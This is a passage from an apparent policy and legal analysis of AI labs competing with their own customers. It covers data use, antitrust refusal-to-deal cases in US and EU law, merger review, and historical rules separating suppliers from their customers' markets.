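Outsiders could easily test an assistant for one kind of favouritism by describing two insurance policies, asking which is better, and then repeating the question with the insurers' names swapped. If the assistant picks the lab's insurer more often than an unknown insurer with identical terms, the name is influencing its answer. This test would catch even unintended bias, such as bias the model learned from the lab's own marketing. It wouldn't show which insurers the assistant looks up when a real customer asks an open question. For that, researchers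 would need a panel of real users, as Farronato and colleagues had for Amazon, and some measure of which insurer suited each user best.

### What a lab can learn from requests

A lab that bills by the token necessarily knows how much each customer uses, how fast that use is growing and which models the customer chooses. The customer's requests reveal far more. An insurer's instructions to a claims agent may contain its rules for spotting fraud. A drugmaker's request for an antibody may name the protein it wants to target, which could be more useful to a competing drug business than a year of billing records.

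Labs' standard business terms limit some uses of customer data. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms barred them from training models on a business customer's content unless the customer agreed. But a lab could keep that promise and still use customer data to compete, for example if its managers looked at billing records to decide which industry to enter. A customer worried about imitation needs a contract that says what the lab may use the data for, and that covers billing records and summaries as well as the text of requests.

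Summaries of customers' messages are easy to overlook because nobody has to read the messages to produce them. OpenAI says it doesn't share users' chats with the companies in its new programme, but it can tell each company the common topics in conversations that mention that company. OpenAI could in principle compile these topics for every company in an industry, which would be useful market research for a lab deciding what to sell.

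A lab could promise to keep such information away from its own businesses. Madsen and Vellodi compare a ban on data use to the legal barriers between divisions of financial firms, and note that Amazon offered European regulators a five-year pledge not to use its sellers' private data. An auditor could check part of a lab's promise by looking at whether anyone working for the lab's insurance business had opened customers' records. But the auditor couldn't tell from access logs what an engineer remembers after changing jobs, or what a chief executive who oversees both divisions mentions in a meeting.

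An auditor could also check which markets a lab enters. If private usage figures predicted those entries better than public information did, the figures would probably be getting through the barrier. Zhu and Liu could look for patterns in 4,852 entries by Amazon, but a lab that has entered only insurance, accounting and drug research has made three, too few for statistics. Its auditor would have to rely on logs, separate staff and dated records of why the lab made each decision.

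### A legal start-up and its supplier

Imagine a start-up that uses a lab's model to check restaurant leases for hidden costs. The start-up points out risky clauses but gives no legal advice, so the lab could offer the same service without owning a law firm. Suppose this was one of ten start-ups that each spent $1 million trying a different legal niche, and the only one to find a profitable market, worth $15 million over its life. Each start-up could therefore expect an average return of $1.5 million for the $1 million it spent.

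The lab would spend $2 million to launch a competing service and earn $10 million from it in a good niche. It could expect to lose $1 million if it picked one of the ten niches blindly, but would make $8 million if it learned from customers' usage which niche was good. Its entry would leave the start-up in that niche with $6 million instead of $15 million, which would reduce the average start-up's expected return to $600,000. Founders who foresaw this wouldn't try any of the ten niches, so the lab would have nothing to copy.

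In this example a data ban works well, because the lab wouldn't enter the market without the data. Madsen and Vellodi set this case aside because the answer is simple, but it may be common among labs' customers, whose niches are hard to judge from outside. A waiting period would also work, but only just. If the lab couldn't use the data until the start-up had earned $7.5 million, half of its $15 million, the start-up would make about $3 million more after the lab entered. The average founder could then expect $1.05 million, and restaurants would eventually get a second supplier and probably lower prices.

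How fair the lab's entry is depends on what it knew and how it found out.

| What the lab used | What it would learn | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| The start-up's website and press coverage | That the niche exists and what customers pay | Nothing, since anyone could do the same |
| The start-up's bills | That this customer is growing quickly | Who opened the billing records |
| Counts of topics across all customers | That demand for lease checks is growing | How many customers each count covers |
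| The start-up's instructions and documents | How the service works | Who opened the requests |
| What the lab's engineers saw while working at the start-up | How the service works and what its clients complain about | Which projects the engineers joined next |

Copying an idea from a public website is ordinary competition, and restaurants benefit from it. Reading the start-up's instructions in order to build the same service is close to taking a trade secret. The cases in between are harder to judge. A bill alone doesn't reveal what the start-up does, but someone at the lab who also looks at its website can identify a business worth copying. Counts of requests by topic don't name customers, but if the start-up sends 90% of all requests about leases, the count for leases is mostly its own data. A lab could avoid this by letting its businesses see only counts that cover many customers, with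 none dominating.

The lab might also have had the idea first. If it can show a plan for a lease service from before the start-up became a customer, the start-up's complaint is weak, even if someone at the lab later saw the start-up's data. Without such a plan, neither side could easily prove what prompted the launch. Labs have already released their own tools in this field. In February 2026 Anthropic released plugins for legal and financial work, and shares fell in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell specialised software to professionals. Brookings thought investors had probably overreacted, because most law firms would still want an outside company to check software they depend on. A plugin for routine legal documents is an obvious product for a lab to build, so its release is no evidence that Anthropic learned from its customers' requests.

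The start-up can partly protect itself. It could divide its requests between two labs, so that neither sees its full growth, or run an open model on its own computers. It could also choose work that a lab wouldn't want. Amazon tended not to compete on products whose sellers had to answer many questions, and a lab might likewise avoid competing with a lease service whose staff spend half the day on the phone with landlords.

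## What antitrust law says about refusing access

An insurer that loses access to a lab's model will look first at its contract. If the contract lets the lab cancel, the insurer's main remaining option is antitrust law, which limits what a powerful company may do to its competitors.

In the United States, Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids companies from monopolising a market. Anyone who sues under it must prove that the company has monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices in a market or exclude competitors from it. They must also prove that the company gained or kept that power by harming competition, and not just by having a better product. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), usually called Trinko, that having a monopoly and charging monopoly prices are both legal on their own.

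A refusal to deal is a company's decision not to supply a competitor, or to supply it only at a price the competitor considers too high. US courts usually allow this, even when the company is a monopolist.

### Four American cases

Otter Tail Power sold electricity to homes and businesses in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas. Each town had room for only one set of local power lines, so Otter Tail competed for franchises to serve whole towns for 10 to 20 years. When its franchises expired in a few towns, the residents voted to distribute power themselves. Otter Tail refused to sell these towns wholesale power or to carry power to them from other suppliers. The village of Elbow Lake built its own power plant, while the town of Hankinson gave up and renewed Otter Tail's franchise.

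In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Otter Tail's refusals were illegal monopolisation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly*, a report on Section 2, explains that the Court found no engineering reason for the refusals and concluded that Otter Tail only wanted to protect its monopoly. Three of the seven justices who took part disagreed because they thought Congress had left such decisions to the federal power regulator.

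*Aspen Skiing* (1985) involved a company that stopped cooperating with a competitor. Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and a smaller company, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint six-day ticket and divided the income according to how many skiers used each mountain. Highlands' share had ranged from 13% to 18.5%. In 1978 the larger company offered a fixed 12.5%, which one of its directors later described as an offer Highlands "could not accept". Highlands rejected it, and the joint ticket ended.

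Highlands then tried to create its own package by buying daily tickets to the other three mountains. The larger company refused to sell them, even at full price. A company official explained, "we will not support our competition". Over four years, Highlands' share of Aspen's skiing fell from 20.5% to 11%. A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled, as antitrust law allows.

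The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The larger company had given up ticket sales and annoyed its own customers, who preferred four mountains to three, and it had no convincing business reason for doing so. The jury could therefore conclude that the company had accepted a short-term loss to weaken Highlands.

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in Trinko. A 1996 law required local telephone monopolies such as Verizon to lease parts of their networks to competitors. In 1999 competitors complained that Verizon was not filling many of their orders, and regulators made it pay $13 million. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T then sued, arguing that Verizon had neglected the orders to discourage customers from switching.

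The Court ruled for Verizon. Verizon had dealt with its competitors only because the law forced it to, so its poor service couldn't show whether it was sacrificing profit to hurt them. It also didn't sell these parts of its network to anyone else. The Court worried more generally that forced sharing discourages investment and requires judges to set prices, which they do badly. It described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of Section 2.

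*linkLine* (2009) extended this reasoning to prices. AT&T sold internet service to households and, under federal rules, also sold access to its lines to competing internet providers. The competitors accused AT&T of a price squeeze, charging competitors a lot for an input while charging customers little for the finished product. The law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Pacific Bell v. linkLine*, explains that the Court rejected price squeezes as a separate offence. The competitors had to show either that AT&T had a duty to supply them or that its retail prices were below cost.

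Suppose a lab charges a claims-handling firm $8 in tokens per claim and sells its own claims service for $10 per claim. If the firm has $3 in other costs per claim, it loses $1 on each claim when it matches the lab's price. If the lab's total cost is $5 per claim, its price is above cost, so this price squeeze is legal unless the lab has a duty to supply the firm.

| Case | Earlier dealings with the competitor | Whether others could buy the same thing | Who won |
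|---|---|---|---|
| *Otter Tail* | It had served the towns' residents | Yes, it carried power for other customers | The government |
| *Aspen Skiing* | Voluntary, for many years | Yes, skiers bought the same lift tickets | The competitor |
| *Trinko* | Only as the law required | No, only competitors entitled to it by law | The monopolist |
| *linkLine* | Only as regulations required | No, only competing internet providers | AT&T |

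### Cancelling access, holding back new models and never releasing one

Suppose a lab buys an insurer and then cancels another insurer's access to its model. This is most like *Aspen Skiing*, because the lab chose to sell to the other insurer, presumably at a profit, and still sells the same model to other customers. The insurer that lost access would have a better case if it had offered to pay the full list price and the lab had refused.

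The lab's best defence might be a shortage of computing power. Aspen Skiing Company lost money by turning away ticket sales, but a lab with more customers than it can serve loses nothing by cutting one off, because it can sell the same computing power to someone else. Anthropic cited a shortage as one reason for reducing Windsurf's supply. A lab could also defend itself by showing that the customer had used answers from the lab's model to train a competing one. A contract term that bans customers from competing with the lab would probably be less persuasive, since it does not show that the refusal had any purpose besides limiting competition.

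A lab could instead keep selling its existing models but reserve all new ones for its own businesses. The insurer could argue that it had for years been buying access to whichever model was newest, and that the lab had ended this arrangement. The lab would reply that each model is a new product and that it had never sold this one to anyone. The lab probably has the better argument, because the model has no list price and a court would have to set one. However, some experts who testified to the Justice Department thought courts could do this by looking at what other customers paid. The price of the lab's previous model would be a reasonable starting point.

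A lab is safest if it never sells its best model, because the model would then be like the parts of Verizon's network that, in the Court's words, existed "only deep within the bowels of Verizon". A lab that gives the model to selected partners is in a weaker position. If a lab with its own insurance business supplied ten insurers that posed no threat to that business but refused one that did, the refused insurer could compare itself to the towns that Otter Tail would not supply.

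These rules give a lab some reason not to start selling to companies it may later compete with. The Justice Department heard the same objection to *Aspen Skiing* and concluded in a report that ending an arrangement generally shouldn't be given much weight. It withdrew the report in May 2009, and courts still distinguish between ending an arrangement and never starting one. The effect on labs is probably small, because a lab would have to give up years of income to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win.

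The experts also suggested other tests. One is whether a refusal makes economic sense apart from its tendency to reduce competition. Another would require a monopolist to accept any offer that covers the cost of supplying a competitor and the profit it loses when customers move to that competitor. Suppose a lab makes $40 a year on each of its own policyholders, and 30% of a competing insurer's customers would otherwise have chosen the lab's insurer. Supplying the competitor then costs the lab an average of $12 a year in lost profit for each of the competitor's customers. Under this test, the lab would have to accept an offer of $12 a year per customer plus the cost of computing. This would protect an insurer that is better than the lab at selling insurance, but it would do little to lower prices, because the lab would keep its monopoly profit.

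### Whether any lab has monopoly power

Probably no lab has monopoly power in the general market for AI models today. A 1945 decision by Judge Learned Hand suggested that 90% of a market is enough for a monopoly, that 60% is doubtful and that 33% is too little. Otter Tail served 91% of the towns in its area, and Aspen Skiing Company had about 80% of the skiing when it ended the joint ticket. Anthropic has only about 40% of sales to businesses. Brookings notes that Anthropic and Google grew dramatically in the two years to the end of 2025 and that OpenAI lost its lead. A market whose leader can lose its position that quickly doesn't look like a monopoly.

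Good alternatives also matter. In *linkLine*, the Court observed that AT&T probably had no duty to supply its competitors because there were new ways to get fast internet service. A lab with two or three close rivals could make the same argument.

An insurer would therefore try to define the market more narrowly, perhaps as its supplier's model alone. Besanson argues that many businesses depend on one lab because switching is expensive, even when several labs sell similar models. The insurer could cite a 1992 case in which independent repair firms sued Kodak for restricting the supply of parts for its copiers. Kodak faced plenty of competition in selling copiers, but owners of its machines still needed its parts. The Supreme Court let the case go to a jury. Since then, lower courts have mostly limited this argument to customers who could not have foreseen the seller's change in policy when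 they bought the product. A customer that signed Anthropic's terms, which forbid competing products, would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen losing access.

A lab could also be far ahead at one task, such as designing antibodies, and have no real competitor for drugmakers' business. But US courts usually look for lasting market power. If other labs catch up within a year, the lab may lose its monopoly long before a trial. The Supreme Court decided Highlands' case seven years after the joint ticket ended.

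Even a lab with a clear monopoly in models would have another defence, because the harm would occur in insurance, a separate market. Under Trinko, a plaintiff who claims that a company is extending its monopoly into a second market must show a "dangerous probability" that the company will monopolise that market too. A lab-run insurer with 5% of policies would fall far short of that. A coding company that might train its own competing model has a better argument, since cutting it off could help the lab keep its monopoly in models.

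Labs would face much more legal risk if they agreed with each other to refuse a customer, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between competitors even if none of them has a monopoly. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each refused the same insurer independently, the insurer would have no Section 1 claim, even though it would be just as badly off.

*Trinko* may be less of an obstacle than these cases suggest. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024), a law review article, argues that the decision has limited relevance to lightly regulated digital markets. The Court relied partly on the fact that regulators had already punished Verizon, and no American agency oversees access to AI models in the same way. But the Court also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and require judges to set prices, and those concerns apply to AI as well.

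### European rules on access

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. Dominance is somewhat easier to prove than monopoly power is under US law. European courts presume it at a market share of 50% or more, and the European Commission considers it unlikely below 40%. Anthropic's share of the business market is close enough to these thresholds that dominance is arguable, though its strong competitors would count against such a finding.

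The traditional test for refusals comes from *Bronner* (1998), which Noerr's *Easier access to (non-)essential digital platforms and other facilities* (2025) describes as a landmark decision. Mediaprint, a large Austrian newspaper publisher, ran the country's only nationwide home-delivery service for newspapers and would not carry a small competitor's paper. The Court of Justice held that this would be an abuse only if three conditions were met:

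- The refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the company asking for access.
- Mediaprint had no objective justification.
- The service was indispensable, meaning that it had no actual or potential substitute.

The small publisher failed this test because it could sell its paper by post and in shops. It also had to show that a second delivery service would be uneconomic even for a newspaper with a circulation as large as Mediaprint's, not just that the publisher itself was too small to afford one.

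This test is very hard for a lab's customers to pass. An insurer can't afford to train a frontier model, but the question under *Bronner* is whether a company as large as the lab could. Several labs have already trained one, so the insurer would almost certainly lose.

The Court of Justice made some refusal-of-access cases easier to prove in *Android Auto* (2025). The energy company Enel had asked Google to make JuicePass, its app for finding and reserving charging stations, work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025). Castillo de la Torre (2025) explains in *Android Auto (C-233/23)* that the authority had tried to meet the *Bronner* test by arguing that drivers had no alternative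 as safe and convenient.

The Court decided that Enel didn't have to meet that test because Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps to use, whereas Mediaprint had built its delivery network for its own newspapers, as Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains. Refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse even if access would only make the app more attractive. Google could still justify a refusal if it had no template for that type of app and providing access would threaten the platform's security or integrity, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). Otherwise it might have to develop the missing software, but could charge a fair price, as Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025) notes.

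A lab's API looks more like Android Auto than like Mediaprint's delivery network, because the lab built it for customers. If the lab were dominant, an insurer that lost access might therefore win without proving that the model was indispensable. It is less clear whether this applies to new models. The insurer could argue that the API is the platform and each model only an update to it, while the lab could argue that it built the new model for its own use. A model that the lab has never offered to anyone would probably fall under *Bronner*. European law thus also favours a lab that never began selling, though European courts consider whom the company built the system for, while American courts look for a sacrifice of profit.

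The two systems differ more when a lab keeps supplying its competitors but gives them worse service. An American court will usually reason, as in *linkLine*, that a company with no duty to supply a competitor has no duty to supply it well. In *Google Shopping* (2024), the Court of Justice upheld a €2.42 billion fine on Google for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while its algorithms pushed competing services down. The *Bronner* test didn't apply, because Google already gave those services access to its search results and the complaint was about unequal treatment. The Court added that whether favouring one's own products is illegal depends on the circumstances, which here included Google's overwhelming position in search and how much the other services relied on it for visitors.

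A dominant lab that slowed down competing insurers could therefore face a serious case in Europe. European law also takes a broader view of where the harm can occur, which would help the insurers. Google was dominant in search and the harm was in price comparison, but the Commission didn't have to prove that Google was about to monopolise that market.

### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, so regulators don't have to prove dominance. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above similar ones from other companies, and requires their ranking conditions to be fair and transparent. It would apply, for example, if a lab were a gatekeeper and its chatbot always listed the lab's own insurer first, but it wouldn't require the lab to sell its model to other insurers.

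The rule covers only services that the Commission has designated. By the end of 2025 it had designated Google Search and several other services, but no chatbot or AI model in its own right. The law already lists search engines and virtual assistants among the services it can cover, so the Commission could designate a chatbot without new legislation. A service normally qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and the company that runs it meets a size test. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the monthly-user threshold.

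Model access is harder to fit into the law. The list includes cloud computing but not AI models, and an API customer is a business that may itself have millions of users. A lab that sells only through an API might never qualify, even if half of Europe's insurers depended on it.

### When a lab buys its way in

A lab that enters an industry by buying a company is also subject to merger law. US law forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, so the government can act before the lab refuses anyone access. The government must show that the lab could harm competitors by restricting access to its model and would have reason to, but it doesn't have to prove that the lab is already a monopolist.

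The best precedent is Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina makes machines that read DNA, and Grail was developing a blood test that looks for many types of cancer at once. Illumina had founded Grail and spun it off, and in 2020 agreed to buy it back for about $7.1 billion. Other companies were developing similar tests and needed Illumina's machines and supplies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued that Illumina could raise their prices, delay their deliveries or give them worse technical help, and would gain from doing so once it owned Grail.

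Illumina offered its American customers a 12-year contract that guaranteed them the same access and prices as Grail. An FTC judge thought this was enough, but the agency's commissioners disagreed and ordered Illumina to sell Grail. In December 2023 a federal appeals court agreed that the evidence supported the FTC's theory of harm, but it sent the case back because the commissioners had held the contract to too high a standard. Illumina only had to prove that the contract would reduce the harm enough that the merger would no longer substantially lessen competition, not that it would remove every possible harm. Illumina gave up Grail anyway and completed the separation in June 2024.

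The European Commission also rejected Illumina's promises and prohibited the deal in 2022. It then fined Illumina €432 million for completing the purchase before the review ended. But in September 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no authority to review the deal. Grail had no sales in Europe, and the countries that had referred the deal to the Commission could not have reviewed it under their own laws. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine.

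A lab buying an insurer today would have an easier time than Illumina did. Grail's competitors had no good alternative to Illumina's machines, while an insurer can choose among several models. The lab could also offer other insurers a long supply contract, and after the appeals court's decision the FTC would have to take that offer seriously. But a useful contract would be difficult to write, because a lab replaces its models every few months, whereas a DNA sequencer stays much the same for years. A promise of equal access would have to cover models that didn't exist when the lab signed it, including any the lab used only inside its own insurer.

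The European ruling matters most for small purchases. Buying a company as small as Mithril Medicine would probably fall below most countries' thresholds for merger review. Some European countries can choose to review deals below their thresholds, and could then ask the Commission to take over. If merger authorities have no such power, a lab could buy a series of tiny drug companies and attract little attention from them until one of the companies became important.

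### Recent European cases

The recent case most like a lab cutting off its customers involves WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Businesses pay to reach their customers through WhatsApp, and some AI companies used the same system to offer general-purpose chatbots. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban those chatbots starting in January 2026, but kept its own assistant, Meta AI, in the app. The new terms still allowed a shop to use AI to answer questions about its orders.

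Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated. In February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that the company had probably broken EU competition rules and that the Commission also intended to impose temporary measures. Meta argued that the chatbots strained a system it had designed for other purposes. A lab that refused access might similarly cite a shortage of computing power.

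In January 2026 the Commission also opened proceedings under the Digital Markets Act to specify how Google must give competing AI services the same access to Android's features that its own Gemini has. Both cases concern access to a popular app or operating system, not a lab's refusal to sell its model. They depend on the strong positions of WhatsApp and Android, which no lab's API has yet matched.

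The Italian order came about two months after Meta announced its new terms, whereas the Court didn't rule in *Android Auto* until seven years after Enel launched its app. An insurer with a few weeks to replace its claims agent would need an order at least as fast as the Italian one, and would have to persuade the authority early on that the lab was probably dominant.

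## Rules that separate suppliers from their customers' markets

An antitrust case usually begins after a customer has lost access, and it can take years. Lawmakers can instead set rules in advance for companies that supply their own competitors. Suppose a lab sells model access to drugmakers and also owns a drug company. Four kinds of rule could limit the conflict:

- Structural separation would bar the lab from owning the drug company.
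- A separate-subsidiary rule would let the lab own it, but only with its own staff, accounts and equipment.
- A duty of equal treatment would require the lab to serve other drugmakers as well as it serves its own.
- An information barrier would keep what drugmakers reveal to the lab away from the lab's drug researchers.

American lawmakers and regulators have tried all four on railroads, telephone companies or banks.

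### Railroads and coal

By 1900, a handful of railroads controlled the market for anthracite, a hard coal. Independent mines needed the same railroads to reach buyers, but the railroads wouldn't give them enough coal cars. Congress had already outlawed this kind of discrimination. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) recounts how Congress went further in 1906 with the commodities clause, which barred a railroad from carrying goods that it had produced or had an interest in. Congress exempted timber because some railroads had built their tracks only to carry it.

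In 1909 the Supreme Court left large gaps in the clause. A railroad could still carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal before the journey began, and it could own shares in a genuinely separate coal company. In 1915 the Court rejected an arrangement between a railroad and a coal company that shared directors and an office. The railroad's vice president was also the coal company's president, and the railroad dictated the contract between them. In 1920, 14 years after Congress passed the clause, the Court separated a railroad from a coal company that belonged to the same holding company.

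Some of the cost fell on railroads that had done what their states wanted. Pennsylvania had passed a law to encourage railroads to develop coal, and some railroads' charters gave them the right to own mines.

Railroads continued to dominate coal after 1906, which some observers blamed on J.P. Morgan and other banks with interests in both industries. Congress repealed the clause in 1995. Most American homes had switched from coal to other fuels long before then, so we can learn little from the repeal about what the clause had achieved.

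A lab could copy the railroads' methods by designing an antibody, selling it to a friendly company before human trials and keeping shares in the buyer. A ban on owning drug companies would therefore also have to cover control and exclusive contracts.

### Telephone companies and computing

In the 1960s, new companies began to process data for customers over telephone lines. The telephone companies wanted to sell this service too, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) worried that they would use their control of the lines against the newcomers. In 1971 it decided that larger telephone companies could sell data processing only through a subsidiary with its own accounts, officers, staff and equipment. The subsidiary couldn't use its parent's name. The parent couldn't sell data processing on its spare computers either, although the FCC accepted that such sales might lower costs.

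The FCC treated services that mixed communication with data processing as communication if the processing was only "incidental", which soon caused trouble. In 1980 a second set of rules, Computer II, instead distinguished basic transmission from "enhanced" services such as email and voicemail. Only the two largest companies, AT&T and GTE, still needed a separate subsidiary for enhanced services.

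In 1986, Computer III allowed telephone companies to sell enhanced services themselves, rather than through a separate subsidiary, if they let competitors connect to their networks on equal terms. They also had to protect information about how customers used the network and keep special accounts to prevent subsidies. A federal appeals court twice rejected the change because the FCC hadn't properly explained why weaker safeguards were enough. An interim order still let local telephone companies sell some of these services without a separate subsidiary.

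Separation delayed some useful services. Baumol and Willig, in *Telephones and Computers*, complained that the FCC was resisting a combination of technologies that customers welcomed. AT&T proposed a voicemail service in the late 1970s, but local telephone companies didn't begin selling one until about ten years later. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimates that by 1994 voicemail was worth $1.27 billion a year to customers beyond what they paid.

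That figure is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how strongly demand responded to price. If demand was one standard error more sensitive than Hausman's best estimate, the value falls to roughly $0.7 billion. The FCC's rules also caused only part of the delay. The court settlement that broke up AT&T kept the local companies out of voicemail for about two years after the FCC had changed its mind.

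Hausman's estimate leaves out anything that independent companies built because the telephone companies couldn't force them out of the market. *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries* (Cannon, 2003) concludes that the FCC's decisions contributed to the internet's success. Even a small contribution could easily be worth more than ten years of voicemail.

Congress loosened the restrictions on telephone companies again in 1996, expecting competition to do the job of the old rules. Khan cites a judgment that this competition "never arrived". But regulators also approved a series of large mergers, so the weaker access rules weren't the only reason.

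### Banks and other businesses

A bank that owns a chain of shops might lend to the chain too cheaply or refuse loans to the chain's competitors. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 tried to prevent this by barring companies that controlled two or more banks from owning most other kinds of business. It gave them two years to sell any such businesses they already owned.

The law did not at first cover holding companies that owned only one bank, so they were free to enter other industries. By 1970 the six largest American banks had each formed such a company, and Congress extended the law to these companies that year. In 2005 Walmart tried to set up a different kind of lender, called an industrial loan company, to process its payments. Critics feared that Walmart would press its bank to overlook credit problems, and Walmart dropped the plan in 2007.

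The separation presumably cost Walmart the money it would have saved by processing its own payments. A bank that owns other businesses may also be able to spread its risks.

The Federal Reserve weakened the separation in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and large banks moved into physical commodities. In 2014 a Senate report accused them of influencing prices, gaining unfair trading advantages and exposing the financial system to risky businesses such as uranium and coal. By then, many of the biggest banks had begun to sell their commodity businesses. The risk to the financial system is a weaker argument for separating labs from other industries than for separating banks, because governments insure bank deposits but not a lab's customers. However, labs face much the same conflict as banks over whom to serve and on what terms.

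### Banks that trade for themselves

A bank that trades for clients sees what they want to buy and could use that knowledge against them. A lab that reads drugmakers' requests is in a similar position. The Volcker Rule, part of a 2010 American law passed after the financial crisis, bars banks from most trading for their own profit. It also aims to stop banks from making risky bets while the government insures their deposits.

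Banks can still hold shares and bonds to sell to clients, and can trade to reduce their own risks. These exceptions are hard to police because holding bonds for clients looks much like betting on their price. In 2012, before the rule took effect, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades it had described as a hedge. Regulators later presumed that any position a bank held for less than 60 days was a bet, unless the bank could show otherwise.

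The rule lets banks handle some of the remaining conflicts with information barriers. When a permitted trade sets a bank against its client, the bank can go ahead if it discloses the conflict, or if it separates the people involved and sets written limits on what they can do. It can't rely on the barrier if it should know that the trade may still harm the client. Banks therefore have to obey a ban as well as maintain barriers. A lab that only promised to keep its drug researchers away from customers' requests would still have a drug business, and so a reason to look at them.

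Banks spent heavily to comply with the Volcker Rule, and some economists think the rule made them less willing to buy bonds from clients in a crisis. Regulators dropped the 60-day presumption in a revision that took effect in January 2020. The pandemic disrupted financial markets within weeks, so it is hard to tell what difference the looser rule made.

### Khan's case for separation

Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, wants lawmakers to consider separation again for dominant online platforms. She argues mainly that separation removes a platform's reason to discriminate, so regulators don't have to catch each instance.

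Enforcing a duty of equal treatment usually depends on complaints from the companies it protects. A small company may not notice that its service has become slightly worse, may be unable to afford an expert to prove it, and may fear retaliation from a supplier it can't do without. Even for a company as large as Bloomberg, which complained in 2011 that the cable company Comcast had put Bloomberg's news channel in a poor position, the FCC took more than two years to reach a final decision. Khan doubts that information barriers would work much better, because they need close monitoring and antitrust agencies have often neglected it.

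Her proposal would ban a platform from owning other businesses only if other companies can't easily avoid the platform and those businesses compete with them. Regulators would review the ban every two or three years. By that standard, there is little reason today to keep Anthropic out of drug research, since drugmakers can choose among several labs. The case would be much stronger if one lab's model became indispensable for finding drugs.

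Khan also notes that most of the historical separations came with a duty of equal access. Both rules would be needed for labs, because a lab that owned no drug company could still favour one drugmaker in return for a share of its profits.

### What separation would cost

The antitrust scholar Hovenkamp (2021) objects that separation wastes economies of scope, the savings from using the same resources for several products. Uber, for example, could add food delivery cheaply because it already had drivers and dispatch software. A lab can use its agents and computing power in many industries. Khan accepts that separation may raise some prices and reduce platforms' investment, but expects more innovation from the companies that depend on those platforms. Whether the added innovation outweighs the losses probably varies by industry.

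Hovenkamp also points out that splitting a company doesn't necessarily create competition. If a manufacturer makes 80% of the world's toasters and 75% of its blenders, separating the two businesses leaves one company with 80% of toasters and another with 75% of blenders. Likewise, if Anthropic sold its drug programmes, the number of frontier labs would stay the same. This is a good objection to using separation to get more labs, but Khan's purpose is to protect competition among the labs' customers.

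A ban could also backfire. Hovenkamp expects that if Amazon couldn't compete with its outside sellers, it might drop their products and sell only its own. Similarly, a lab barred from competing with drugmakers might stop supplying them if its own drug business was worth more than their fees.

Hovenkamp generally prefers narrow court orders, such as one that makes new phones offer a choice of search engines. But he concedes that the argument for structural remedies is stronger when the alternative is an order to supply a competitor, because the court then has to set the terms and settle later disputes. *Breaking up Big Tech*, by Schinkel and van Oosten, suggests a compromise called "smart cuts", which would separate a platform's core functions with as little damage as possible to the rest.

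Brookings opposes barring labs from selling applications, because the labs' skills can benefit customers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page lists a stricter idea, a "Glass-Steagall for AI," among reforms for Congress to consider after a possible AI crash. The name refers to a 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking.

A separation rule would require Anthropic to give up either its drug programmes or its drugmaker customers. It would almost certainly give up the programmes, which have not yet produced anything to sell. The main losers might be children with rare muscle diseases, if no other company took over the research.

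### Three proposals tested on a drug company

Equal treatment is the more popular idea for AI. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, contains a draft law that would ban unreasonable discrimination among "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, usage limits and access to new versions of a model. A lab could still charge more for faster service, but it would have to publish its prices and its reasons for refusing customers. It couldn't charge customers for switching to another model. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) made the same case in May.

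Suppose a lab has a drug subsidiary that buys model access, and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk buys it too. Under the draft, the lab couldn't give its subsidiary a newer model than Novo Nordisk gets without a good reason. But if the lab's own employees develop the drugs, as at Anthropic, the draft may not apply, because it compares how a lab treats its customers, and employees aren't obviously customers. Ramzanali and Rajan do want their principle to cover a lab's "own uses".

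The draft's data rule has a similar gap. It bars a lab from using private information from a customer's app to compete "with that app". If the lab learned from Novo's requests which protein Novo was targeting and then developed a competing antibody, it would be competing with Novo's drug, not its app. Lawmakers could fix both problems with a few words.

An older bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have stopped the largest online platforms from favouring their own products or using business users' private data to compete with those users. A Senate committee approved it in 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Ramzanali and Rajan think it would probably have covered AI models, but they prefer a law that applies without the government first designating each platform. Brookings considers a new law of this kind necessary but unlikely in the current political climate.

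The Act would have been poorly suited to regulating a drug company run by an AI lab. Its main bans covered products that businesses offer on the platform, such as batteries on Amazon. A drugmaker may use a lab's model to find a drug, but it sells the drug through hospitals and pharmacies.

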